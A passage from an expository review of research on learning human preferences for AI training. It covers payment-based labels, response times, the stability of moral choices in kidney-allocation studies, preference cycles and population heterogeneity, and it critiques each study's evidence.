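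A more flexible model fitted to the same votes can't solve the problem. Xing proves that if attention can differ for every pair and there are no defaults, any scores that agree with the majorities fit the frequencies perfectly. For example, values of 2, 1 and 0 fit the table, and so do values of 100, 1 and 0. The frequencies then contain no more information about trade-offs than error-free choices would. If the defaults are unknown too, any scores fit, whatever order they rank the options in.

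More votes are also a poor substitute for attention. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to establish which of two answers is better. For safety, the important cases may be those with hidden flaws, such as a fluent answer that is subtly misleading. Giving raters more time, better information or help with checking could reveal a flaw that extra votes from hurried raters would not.

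Some evidence suggests that scores don't capture everything in the comparisons, though it doesn't identify attention as the cause. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from pairs of language models. The cyclic part of the log-odds made up 4.2% of the total, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise. Xing acknowledges that pooling different people and prompts could also cause this difference. The evidence was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side.

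### Asking people what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum respond to their own proof by collecting numbers. A labeller picks the better of two answers, then gives the largest amount they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Training adjusts the scores to minimise

loss = sum over all pairs of (score of better answer − score of worse answer − payment)²

With complete and accurate payments, the model with the highest average score is always preferred. The proof assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent. Scores for answers to different prompts don't need to share a zero point, because only the improvements matter.

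Five labellers gave more than 25,000 of these judgements, and reported that each took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The amounts in two examples are at least in a sensible order. One labeller valued a full answer about data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was the error message "#NAME?", while a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13.

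The payments were hypothetical, which Whitfill and Slocum defend by citing a review that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. Some labels weren't amounts of money, because they also tried setting one reference improvement to 1 and asking labellers to value other improvements relative to it. They divided each labeller's numbers by that labeller's standard deviation, which stops people who give large numbers from dominating but also removes any real difference in how strongly people feel. Labellers agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set, and each judgement in the training data came from only one person.

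To check whether the payments contained useful information, the researchers trained one model on payments and another on plain choices, then used both to predict held-out payments. The model trained on payments had 56% lower squared error. Pure noise would not have helped, so the payments follow some learnable pattern. The test doesn't compare the two kinds of data fairly, though, because only one model had seen any payments. The researchers also object that the payments don't follow the logistic curve in Bradley–Terry. This mismatch isn't evidence against the formula, because the curve describes how answers to one question vary, while the payments vary across thousands of different questions.

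A fairer test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which whole model they preferred. Training on payments selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, payments led to an acceptable result 92% of the time and choices 33% of the time, with a tie counted as a success for both. This is the best evidence that the payments capture trade-offs. Treating every prompt as equally important also usually worked, even though the proof shows it can't always work. The researchers expanded this version of the experiment after a promising pilot, so the results may somewhat overstate the advantage of payments.

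They then trained a chatbot on each kind of data. A separate AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether two answers differed mainly in substance or style.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with each case weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Cases that differed mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
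| Cases that differed mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard, wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 33.3% | 33.7% |
| MMLU | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| AGIEval | 30.5% | 30.6% |

As one would hope, training on payments reduced accuracy on style, increased it somewhat on substance, and made almost no difference on the last three benchmarks, which have objectively correct answers. But both models ranked answers barely better than chance, and both lost more than 94% of their Arena-Hard contests. The results also depended heavily on how closely training kept the model to its starting point. Other settings moved the first figure for payments down to 34% or up to 65%. In a simulation where another reward model supplied exact differences in value, training on those differences raised the average reward by 50%, so the idea works when the numbers are accurate. The real-data results are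 too weak to show that five people's hypothetical payments are accurate enough.

### Strength without numbers

People can also show how much something matters without naming an amount. One way is to choose between lotteries, as in the three-holidays example. If the spelling correction is worth 0.2 and the medical one 100, a developer should be indifferent between the spelling correction for certain and a one-in-500 chance of the medical one. Skalse and colleagues prove that choices between lotteries over whole courses of behaviour identify the total reward of each course, apart from the zero point and the unit, even when the choices contain no noise.

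This assumes that people value a lottery at its average, which many don't do in the Allais paradox. Questions about very small chances are also hard to answer, since few people know whether they would prefer one chance in 500 to one in 300. Knox and colleagues suggest a related approach where raters judge decisions instead of outcomes. With a prize of 11, a rater who approves of the gamble would rank it above playing safe even after a loss. The ranking shows whether the gamble is worth taking, but only if raters can recognise a good decision that turned out badly.

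Another way is to ask the person to compare differences directly, such as which correction improves the model more. One answer would distinguish Rosa from Karl, but it wouldn't show whether the medical correction outweighs two spelling corrections, or fifty. For that, the interviewer needs a series of improvements that the person judges to be equally large, to use like the marks on a ruler. In 1955 Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet stated 11 conditions under which such comparisons determine a utility function except for its zero and unit. According to *On the notion of measurable utility* (2023), they defended introspection as a solid basis for these judgements. The method assumes that people can rank differences consistently, including differences they would never have to choose between, and that there are enough options to make the steps equal.

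Even rough information about how strongly someone prefers one option to another can fill in missing comparisons. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that if someone strongly prefers A to C and only weakly prefers A to B, then B must rank above C, even though the person was never asked to compare B and C.

Response times can be recorded without asking an extra question. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that a larger difference in utility at the moment of choice always produces a faster answer. They then prove that some choices reveal a preference whatever the shape of the noise. If at least as many answers favour X as Y before every possible cut-off time, the person doesn't prefer Y. For the choice between $1 and the lottery, the test is inconclusive, because the fastest answers all favour the lottery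 while most answers favour the dollar. This is better than the wrong conclusion an analyst would reach by assuming symmetric noise.

If the noise is symmetric, decision times also allow comparisons of preference strength. Suppose the driver chooses the highway over the city road 80% of the time, and over the coast road 60% of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that one should compare percentiles of the decision times for the highway choices, rather than averages. Each percentile is the losing share divided by the winning share, which gives the 25th for choices against the city road and the 67th for choices against the coast road. If the coast road percentile is the longer time, the coast road is closer to the highway in utility, so it ranks above the city road.

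Xing reanalysed a perceptual experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The time taken to make a single choice gave a little information about the size of the difference, while the choice itself gave almost none. The task had a correct answer that the experimenters knew, so the result may not apply to preferences.

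*Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) assumes that response time depends on how easily a person can tell two options apart, which is also what made choice frequencies misleading in the spelling example. A rater can spot a misspelt word in a second but may need a minute to check a dose, so a method that treats faster choices as stronger preferences would rank the spelling correction as more important.

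People also differ in how fast they work, so Kaufmann and colleagues only rank response times, and only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one rater. In simulations, their method needed 61–83% as much data as Bradley–Terry to reach the same performance. On real comparisons of text from 227 crowdworkers, response times didn't help, perhaps because the workers also had to fill in ratings and justifications. Asking whether a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Using the degree of agreement among four raters raised it by 3.0 points. But agreement is another measure of how often people make the same choice, and all four raters would pick the corrected spelling even if they cared little about it.

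## Whether inconsistent answers are errors, conflicts or changes of mind

Suppose someone decides on Monday that one of two patients should get a kidney, and on Thursday that the other should. They may have made an error on one of the two days, may be torn between the patients, or may have changed their mind. How a method should learn from both answers depends on which it was. Averaging the answers makes sense for errors, but it would hide a conflict, and after a change of mind it would mix a view the person holds with one they have given up.

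Errors, conflicts and changes of mind should produce different patterns of answers. Errors should be scattered, mostly on pairs that the person ranks almost equally, and should be as common within one session as between sessions. People in conflict should often decline to choose when they can, and slightly improving one option shouldn't resolve the conflict. People who change their minds should give consistent answers within a session, but less consistent ones as more time passes between sessions.

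### The same questions for two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between two kidney patients 60 times per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The first study recruited 30 people and described each patient by years of life gained, child dependents, drinking and serious crimes. The second recruited 82 people and described each patient by years of life gained, elderly dependents, waiting time, obesity and the hours the patient could work afterwards. The researchers analysed only the people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

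Six pairs appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and which side each patient appeared on so that people wouldn't recognise the pairs. They designed three of the pairs to be uncontroversial and three to divide people. In one controversial pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life and work 10 hours a week, while patient B would gain 20 years, work 30 hours a week and had waited two years longer. People chose patient A 63% of the time.

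For each person and pair, the stability score is the share of answers that went to the patient the person chose more often.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs designed to be uncontroversial | 99.0% to 99.5% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Pairs designed to be controversial | 89.7% to 95.3% | 85.8% to 87.9% |

Two of the first study's "controversial" pairs did not divide people much. On the four that did, people departed from their usual choice 10% to 14% of the time, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

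Carelessness explains little of this. Someone who answers without looking will pick the "wrong" patient half the time, so a reversal rate of 1% on uncontroversial pairs means that at most about 2% of answers were given this way. In the second study, people also had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. The unusual answers were not hasty either, since on the three controversial pairs, answers that went against a person's usual choice took between 1.4 and 4.6 seconds longer on average than the others.

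The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the reversals either. One uncontroversial pair differed on all five features, just as the controversial ones did, yet its stability was 99%. Boerstler and colleagues scored the patients by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers, and the gap between two patients' scores mattered more. Answers were more stable when the gap was larger (a correlation of 0.43 on the controversial pairs). Part of this correlation is circular, because the answers used to fit the scores included those on the repeated pairs. If someone keeps switching between two patients, the model will give the two similar scores whatever the reason for the switching.

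Errors on near-equal options and conflict would both produce this pattern. As Flanigan and Si's model illustrates, the difference between two options in a weighted sum can be near zero whether the reasons on each side are strong or weak. Both explanations also fit the longer response times. These results are evidence against inattention, but they don't show whether people judged imprecisely or were torn.

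### What a stability score leaves out

The score does not depend on the order of the answers. A person who chooses patient A in the first eight sessions and patient B in the last two has a stability of 80%. So does someone who chooses B only in the third and seventh sessions. The first record looks like a change of mind and the second like scattered errors.

It also has no fixed value for indecision. Someone who tossed a fair coin at each of 20 presentations would score about 59% on average, because chance usually puts one patient slightly ahead. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a person could be following a stable strategy. If two patients seem equally deserving, picking either is consistent with that view, even though the result would matter a great deal to the patients.

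To look for change more directly, the researchers trained a separate prediction model on each session's answers and measured how often two models agreed across all possible pairs of patients (5.76 million in the second study). For comparison, they did the same with answers generated by a fixed rule, such as "longest wait first, then most dependents".

| Source of the two models | First study | Second study |
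|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| One person in two sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| A fixed rule in two sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The fixed rule never changes, so it falls short of 100% because the model is learned from only 60 answers. People fell another seven to nine points short, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the fixed rule also never makes errors, and a person with constant values who sometimes errs on close pairs would fall short of it too. Simulating such a person would have been a fairer comparison.

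The six-point gap between the table's first two rows also understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. The models of different people used all their sessions, while the models of the same person used only one session each and were therefore less accurate.

### Signs of drift

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, offers better evidence of change. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session again had 60 pairs of kidney patients, now described by eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, participants reversed their choices 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Reversals were least common when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

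Keswani and colleagues also found more reversals on pairs whose patients had similar scores. They estimated each person's weights only from pairs that weren't repeated, so this result avoids the circularity in the earlier study. People who considered more features also reversed their answers more often.

The models fitted to a person's separate sessions agreed less as the time between the sessions grew. Errors at a constant rate can't produce such a decline. But the correlation was weak (−0.12) and was calculated across everyone's sessions together, so it may be that people who left long gaps were less careful.

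Signs of drift were clearer among the 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both less stable than the median. For this group, a model trained on one session usually made more mistakes the further ahead it had to predict. The increase was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and narrowly missed significance for the second.

A model trained on people's first session may predict their later answers poorly because they changed their minds, or because they grew careless and their answers became harder to predict from any data. Training a model on the last session and testing it on the first could distinguish the two. This model would also predict poorly if people had changed their minds, but if they had only become careless, it would predict their early, careful answers better than their late ones.

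Keswani and colleagues also report that the importance of features shifted considerably over time in this group, with a correlation of 0.74 between the size of the shift and the session number. This adds little, because their measure sums the changes from one session to the next. It can only rise, even for someone with constant values, if the fitted weights vary between sessions.

The 196 people with more stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and looked only at what mattered most to them. Or they may have worked out what mattered most by making the choices, in which case their later answers represent their values better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, no matter how long they are collected, because the reason for the change isn't recorded.

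### When people can decline to choose

The kidney studies by McElfresh and colleagues let some people flip a coin instead of choosing. The totals from their pilot already count against treating a coin flip as half a vote for each patient. (Their significance test treats the 15 answers from each person as if they came from 15 people, so it overstates the certainty.)

The results for single questions are more revealing than the totals. The table shows four of the 15.

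| | Forced group: majority, minority | Free group: majority, minority, coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Question 6 | 57, 3 | 55, 0, 7 |
| Question 10 | 54, 6 | 22, 5, 35 |
| Question 9 | 43, 17 | 29, 8, 25 |
| Question 11 | 43, 17 | 41, 12, 9 |

Among people who had to choose a patient, the votes on questions 6 and 10 were almost the same, with at least nine in ten favouring one patient. In the group that could flip a coin instead, 7 people did so on one of these questions and 35 on the other. Questions 9 and 11 had identical votes in the first group but very different numbers of coin flips in the second. Across all 15 questions, there is zero correlation between how evenly the first group split and how often the second group flipped a coin, after correcting one count that doesn't match the published total.

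If coin flips came from the same near-ties that cause errors, they should be more common where the forced votes were closer. The comparison isn't decisive, because a group can split evenly when every member is certain. But it shows that a lopsided forced vote doesn't mean people thought the choice was justified, since most of those who could avoid choosing on question 10 did so.

In their second study, McElfresh and colleagues also tried to infer the cause of indecision from the answers of 132 people who weren't given the option to flip a coin. A model in which people are undecided when the patients are too close gave new answers a typical probability of about 63%, compared with 58% for a standard model without indecision. A model in which people are undecided when the patients are too far apart did exactly as well. Since the two explanations are opposites, forced answers evidently contain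 very little information about why people hesitate.

Neither study repeated its questions, so nobody knows whether people flip a coin on the same pairs on which they would reverse themselves. If they do, many of the reversals that Boerstler and colleagues recorded come from people who would rather not have chosen.

### Language models that seldom hesitate

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put kidney questions from these studies to nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across 14 forced choices, 17% of people's answers went to the less popular patient, but only 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers did. When the researchers added a coin flip as an option, the models hardly ever chose it. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients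 are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

The forced-choice figures aren't directly comparable, because the human figure mostly reflects disagreement between people, while a model's 60 answers per question come from one system. It is better to compare a model with one person answering repeatedly, for whom Boerstler and colleagues found a reversal rate of about 1% on uncontroversial pairs. By that standard, the models aren't unusually consistent. Dickerson and colleagues defend their comparison on the grounds that a single deployed model may advise everyone, so its answers ought to reflect the range of human judgement. The coin-flip results are clearer evidence of a difference, since models rarely chose to flip a coin and individual people often did when they had the option.

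Describing patient B before patient A also changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice in 36% of the scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in none. Nearly all the changes occurred in scenarios where the patients had different numbers of dependents. Repeating a question in the same words would therefore miss much of a model's inconsistency.

Training on human answers led models to flip the coin. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's remaining ten. The best model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. But when the models flipped the coin, the person had picked a patient more than 60% of the time, and the models missed more than 75% of the people's coin flips. The researchers conclude that the models hadn't learned when indecision is appropriate. The problem was partly unavoidable, because people differ in what makes them hesitate and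 the prompts described only the patients, not the person answering.

### Whether anyone chooses in a circle

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published an experiment designed to find cycles, a particular kind of inconsistency, in individuals' preferences. It used five gambles, each with a slightly smaller prize than the one before and a slightly better chance of winning it. In modern money, they ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $22.40. Someone choosing between neighbouring gambles might ignore the difference of one chance in 24 and always take the larger prize. Between the first and last gambles, the same person would notice the difference in chances and take the safer one, which completes a cycle. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* uses the same kind of threshold rule to illustrate how a theory can predict cycles.

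Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most likely to choose this way. Each person made each of the ten comparisons 20 times. He counted a gamble as preferred when a person chose it more than half the time, and concluded that some of these majority preferences formed cycles.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show what is wrong with this criterion. A student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two places to meet. She always picks the one nearer to where she teaches that day, so on any given day she has an ordinary ranking by distance. But she teaches in three different buildings, and her ranking changes with the building. When the student adds up her choices over 30 offers of each pair, they form a cycle: she picked the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop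 over the alumni center 20 times.

Her three percentages total 200%, the most a mixture of rankings allows when three options are compared in a circle. Another adviser chooses the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 30% of the time. These choices contain no majority cycle, but their percentages total 210%, so no mixture of rankings can produce them. The driver whose choices fit no Bradley–Terry scores has a total of 186%, well under the limit.

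Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data. Six of the eight people broke the limit, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, adding gambles with equal average winnings and gambles for prizes such as coffee and film rentals. Two of the 54 records broke the limit significantly, no more than the two or three expected by chance. But both came from the same student, with p-values below 0.01, which is harder to attribute to chance, so that student may really have chosen in cycles.

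Passing the test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives an example of two people who each answer the same three questions in 100 separate blocks.

| Answers within a block | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B over C | 33 | 0 |
| C over A over B | 33 | 0 |
| B over C over A | 34 | 0 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
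| The reverse cycle | 0 | 34 |

The first person never chooses in a cycle and the second always does, yet both choose A over B 66% of the time, and their other percentages differ by at most one point. Only the combinations of choices within each block distinguish them. The second person's behavior is odd, since Tversky's theory gives no reason to cycle in both directions. Someone who consistently followed the predicted cycle would violate the limit, so the test is still useful for checking the theory it was meant for.

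Birnbaum agrees that the evidence for cycles is weak but prefers a different method. He asks each question twice within a block and assumes that the person's real preferences don't change during the block, so if the two answers differ, one must be an error. If e is the chance of an error on a question, the two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). A researcher who knows the error rates can then estimate how often each ranking or cycle was the person's real preference.

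Later results disagree somewhat. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that Tversky's analysis didn't allow participants to have different true orders. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that neither their study nor other recent attempts reproduced his pattern, and that few individuals chose as threshold theories predict. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, describe a reanalysis of six replications in which many individuals' majority choices formed cycles that a model of their choices predicted. A mixture of rankings can also produce majority cycles, but there is no particular reason to expect those cycles to match the predicted ones.

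On balance, these studies support shifting rankings and errors over stable cycles as explanations for inconsistent answers, at least for small gambles. They are weaker evidence about moral or political values, where people have more considerations to weigh and no prizes or probabilities to calculate with. Regenwetter and colleagues also warn that forced choices are poorly suited to this question because they don't allow ties or unranked pairs.

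### An experiment to separate them

A better experiment could take most of its design from the kidney studies. Interviewers would ask each person about the same pairs twice per session over several weeks, as Boerstler and colleagues did. In half of the sessions, people could also answer "can't decide". Interviewers would repeat some pairs with a small improvement to one patient's prospects, such as an extra year of life. When someone's answer changed, the interviewer would sometimes ask why.

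The repeats separate errors from changes of mind by extending Birnbaum's reasoning. Let w be how often two answers from the same session differ and b how often two answers from different sessions differ. If errors are independent and equally common throughout, the chance c that the person's real preference has changed between the sessions is

c = (b − w) / (1 − 2w)

Suppose answers differ 18% of the time within a session and 26% of the time between sessions. The error rate is then 10%, and the preference has changed in 0.08/0.64, or 12.5%, of cases. If the two rates of disagreement were equal, errors or indecision would explain all the inconsistency. For someone like the adviser, whose ranking differs from day to day, the rate between sessions would be higher than the rate within them but wouldn't keep growing as the sessions got further apart.

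The other two additions, a "can't decide" option and an extra year of life for one patient, separate errors from conflict. Someone who has a real preference but makes errors should still mostly choose when "can't decide" is available, and the extra year should noticeably shift their choices on close pairs. Someone in conflict should answer "can't decide" on the same pairs where they reversed themselves in the forced sessions, and the extra year should make little difference. Someone who finds the patients equally good would also answer "can't decide" at first, but would choose once one patient had the extra year.

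An experiment of this size would give clearer answers about groups than about individuals. Six pairs asked twice in each of ten sessions give 60 within-session comparisons per person. If the two answers differ in 18% of those comparisons, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten percentage points, which is wider than the gap between 18% and 26%. A developer who wants to know whether a particular user has changed their mind would have to ask many more questions or ask the user directly.

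## Whether one ranking can stand for many people

The kidney researchers could ask one person the same question twenty times, but most preference datasets have only one answer to each question, and the answers come from many people. When those answers conflict, people may be making errors or they may want different things, and a method that fits one ranking to everybody treats both as noise.

### Opposite groups and coin flips

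Suppose half the drivers in a city give the highway a score of 2, the city road 0 and the coast road −2, while the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. All of them choose with Bradley–Terry noise. The first half take the highway over the city road 88% of the time and the second half 12% of the time, so the pooled choices split evenly on this pair, as they do on the other two.

In a second city, nobody cares which road they take and every driver flips a coin. The pooled answers are again 50–50 on every pair, so we can't tell the two cities apart from this data, however much we collect. The difference matters for an assistant that recommends roads, because any road would suit the coin flippers, but in the divided city the highway is the best road for half the drivers and the worst for the rest.

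Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove the point with a single example, in which users score an option by a weighted sum of its features. If half the users have the same weights as the other half but with the signs reversed, every pooled comparison comes out at 50%. The same cancelling happens within larger populations, where equal numbers of opposite users affect the pooled percentages exactly as people choosing by coin flip would. The proof requires exact opposites, so it doesn't apply if all train passengers like faster and cheaper trains and differ only in how much.

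Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, drop the weighted sum, look at one question at a time, and allow for people who would rather not choose. Suppose 73% of forced answers favour the highway, and undecided people pick at random when forced. Up to 54% of the answers could then come from undecided people, with the remaining 46% from people who all prefer the highway. The same split could also arise if nobody is undecided and 73% of people always take the highway, or if everyone is alike and takes it on 73 days out of 100.

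A developer should probably average out errors, personalise where people differ and ask further questions where they can't decide. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer can't tell from anonymous forced answers which of these is right. They also assume that undecided people pick at random, but in the kidney pilot, people who would have flipped a coin seemed to favour the more popular patient when they had to choose. If undecided people lean like this, the pooled percentage doesn't even give the balance of opinion among people who have a preference.

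### Adding a third option

The two cities do look different if each driver picks a favourite from all three roads at once. In the divided city, 44% pick the highway, 44% the coast road and 12% the city road, which drivers pick only by error. The coin flippers pick each road a third of the time. When drivers choose between only two roads, one half of the divided city takes away whatever the other half adds to a road's share, but with three roads the two halves no longer cancel out.

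One set of three roads isn't enough by itself. A uniform population that disliked the city road could also split 44, 12 and 44, although it would then choose the highway over the city road 79% of the time in a straight comparison. The general result therefore requires options that vary. It comes from economics, where Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, proved that choices can reveal how weights are distributed across a population. Chidambaram and colleagues brought the theorem into language model training. In their version, one answer per person is enough, given infinitely many people, if these conditions hold:

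- Each person chooses from at least three options.
- The options' features vary in every direction, at least slightly.
- The options a person sees don't depend on that person's weights.
- Extreme weights are rare enough.

The theorem also assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features and that errors follow the usual exponential formula. It describes what could be learned from unlimited data, and the experiments suggest that real amounts of data reveal much less. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, who each gave one answer about which phrase suited them. They trained a separate model for each group their method found and checked how often the best-matching model ranked a user's preferred phrase higher.

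| Training data | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Pairs, separate models | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Threes, separate models | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved results for the opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but closed only about a quarter of the gap between one model for everyone and models given information about which personality was which. The latter models also had more data. For the remaining personality, a single model did better when trained on pairs instead.

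### Knowing who gave each answer

Pairwise answers also work if the developer knows which ones came from the same person, so the paper's subtitle, "The Necessity of Ternary Preferences", overstates the case. Drivers in the divided city who answer the highway question twice contradict themselves 21% of the time, while two drivers picked at random contradict each other 50% of the time. Among the coin flippers, both figures are 50%.

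Saravanan and colleagues use this gap to measure how much people differ. They score a highway answer as +1 and a city road answer as −1, then average each person's scores over many repetitions. The variance of those averages across people is twice the gap between the two rates of contradiction. It is zero when everybody has the same tendencies, however noisy, and 1 when half the people always choose the highway and the other half always choose the city road. A "can't decide" button provides the remaining unknown, the share of undecided people, so the repetitions and the button together distinguish all three explanations.

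The kidney data allow a rough comparison between how often different people disagree and how often one person's answers change. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, 63% of the answers about one pair were for patient A, so two answers from different people would differ about 47% of the time. Judging by the stability scores, two answers from the same person differed roughly a quarter of the time at most. The gap is at least 20 points, so people really did disagree with one another. This calculation assumes that repeated answers are independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, an error will look like a settled view.

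Chidambaram and colleagues prove that if a person's preferences follow a weighted sum of features, asking that person sufficiently varied questions can reveal the weights. But the number of questions needed grows with the number of features. A neural network may use thousands of features, and few people will answer that many questions, so the usual compromise is to pool people who answer alike.

How much separate models help depends on the groups. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users from polling data for Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions per user and no country labels. Compared with one model for everyone, separate models predicted British users' choices 3 points better and Pakistani users' choices 1 point better, but did slightly worse for Indonesia and Mexico. Even models trained on users grouped by their actual country gained at most 2.5 points. The small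 gains aren't surprising, since people within each country also disagree a great deal.

### Several sets of weights on one set of meanings

The groups in that experiment have no description except a trained model. In their study of Swiss train choices, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead describe each group by its value weights. They assume that everyone in a society shares one grounding, so "comfort" means the same to all, but that the weights differ between groups. A society's value system then consists of the shared grounding, a list of weight sets, and a record of which set applies to each person. The list can have one set for everyone or one for each person.

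They judge the result by three measures:

- Coherence is how often the learned grounding agrees with people's answers about single values, such as which of two routes is more comfortable.
- Representativeness is how often a person's own choices match the ranking of the group they belong to, averaged over people.
- Conciseness is how often the two most similar groups' rankings disagree about a pair. If it is zero, at least two of the groups are duplicates.

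More groups usually raise representativeness and lower conciseness. To balance the two, the researchers look for the highest value of

index = conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

among solutions whose coherence is as high as possible.

One neural network for each value computes how well a route serves it, and the algorithm alternates between sorting people and fitting weights:

1. Start with arbitrary networks and arbitrary weights for each group.
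2. Put each person in the group whose weights best predict that person's choices.
3. Adjust the networks and the weights so that each group's ranking fits its members better and differs more from the other groups' rankings. Whenever coherence drops below its best level so far, increase the penalty for getting the values' meanings wrong.
4. Return to step 2 and repeat.

This kind of procedure tends to settle on the nearest decent solution, so the researchers keep several candidates and occasionally add a group, remove one or change the networks at random.

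### What the Swiss choices show

The table gives averages over ten runs for the 388 travellers, who made nine choices each.

| Value system | People | Time, cost, comfort weights | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 388 | 0, 0, 0.99 | 80.7% |
| Comfort group | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time group | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost group | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% |
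| All three groups | 388 | | 84.5% |

Using three systems instead of one adds 3.8 points, or about one more correctly matched choice for every three people. Some improvement would appear even if the groups weren't real, because the algorithm puts each person in the group that best fits their nine choices. The algorithm also always used as many groups as the researchers allowed, so its use of three doesn't show that there are three. The index was highest with two groups, which matched 81.5% of choices, but the researchers preferred three because the gain in representativeness was easier to see.

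Better evidence comes from facts the algorithm never used. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but only 9% of the whole sample. That is about 20 people where one would expect 8, which is very unlikely to be chance. The cost group had twice the usual share of shoppers, but that means only six people instead of three. Its members also had lower incomes and fewer cars, which fits a concern with cost.

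These patterns may reflect the kind of trip more than the traveller's own values. Someone whose employer pays the fare has good reason to put time first, but might put cost first on a family holiday. Each traveller reported only one kind of trip, so the data can't show whether a person's weights would stay the same on another kind.

Coherence was 100% in every run, but this shows only that the networks learned the researchers' rules, not that the travellers share a grounding. The researchers wrote the rules themselves (a shorter journey serves time efficiency, a cheaper ticket serves cost efficiency), applied them to the routes, and gave the networks the same route details to learn from. Nobody asked the travellers what the values meant, so coherence would still be 100% even if two travellers had entirely different ideas of comfort.

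The weights warrant even more caution. The single system put nearly all its weight on comfort, the value the researchers had defined least precisely. Their comfort rule left 28% of cases open, and in those the network could rank the routes by anything, including time and price. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the model exploited this, so part of the weight listed under comfort may reflect time and cost.

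That can't explain everything, because even if the model got every free case right, it must have matched about 73% of the others, where the researchers' rule fixed the order. Comfort, as they defined it, did predict choices fairly well. But the weights are sensitive to the training method. When the researchers stopped raising the penalty for wrong meanings, the single system's weights changed to 0.15 for time, 0.35 for cost and 0.50 for comfort, and it matched 89.5% of choices. When they learned the meanings before the weights, it matched only 75.0%. These differences are larger than the gain from adding groups.

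The supplement also reports a plain Bradley–Terry model with no named values, fitted to all 388 people as if they were one person. It matched 96.4% of choices, far more than the three groups did. The researchers take this to mean that people's rankings are more complicated than a weighted sum of simple values, and they accept lower accuracy in exchange for an explanation.

The 96.4% figure also doesn't show that the travellers hardly differ. Every traveller judged different pairs of trips, so a flexible model rarely has to reconcile two people's answers to the same question. Networks of the size described have about 2,700 adjustable numbers between them, for 3,492 choices, so they could memorise many of the answers. Testing each model on choices it hadn't seen would show how much of the 96.4% comes from memorising.

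### Firefighters and cars

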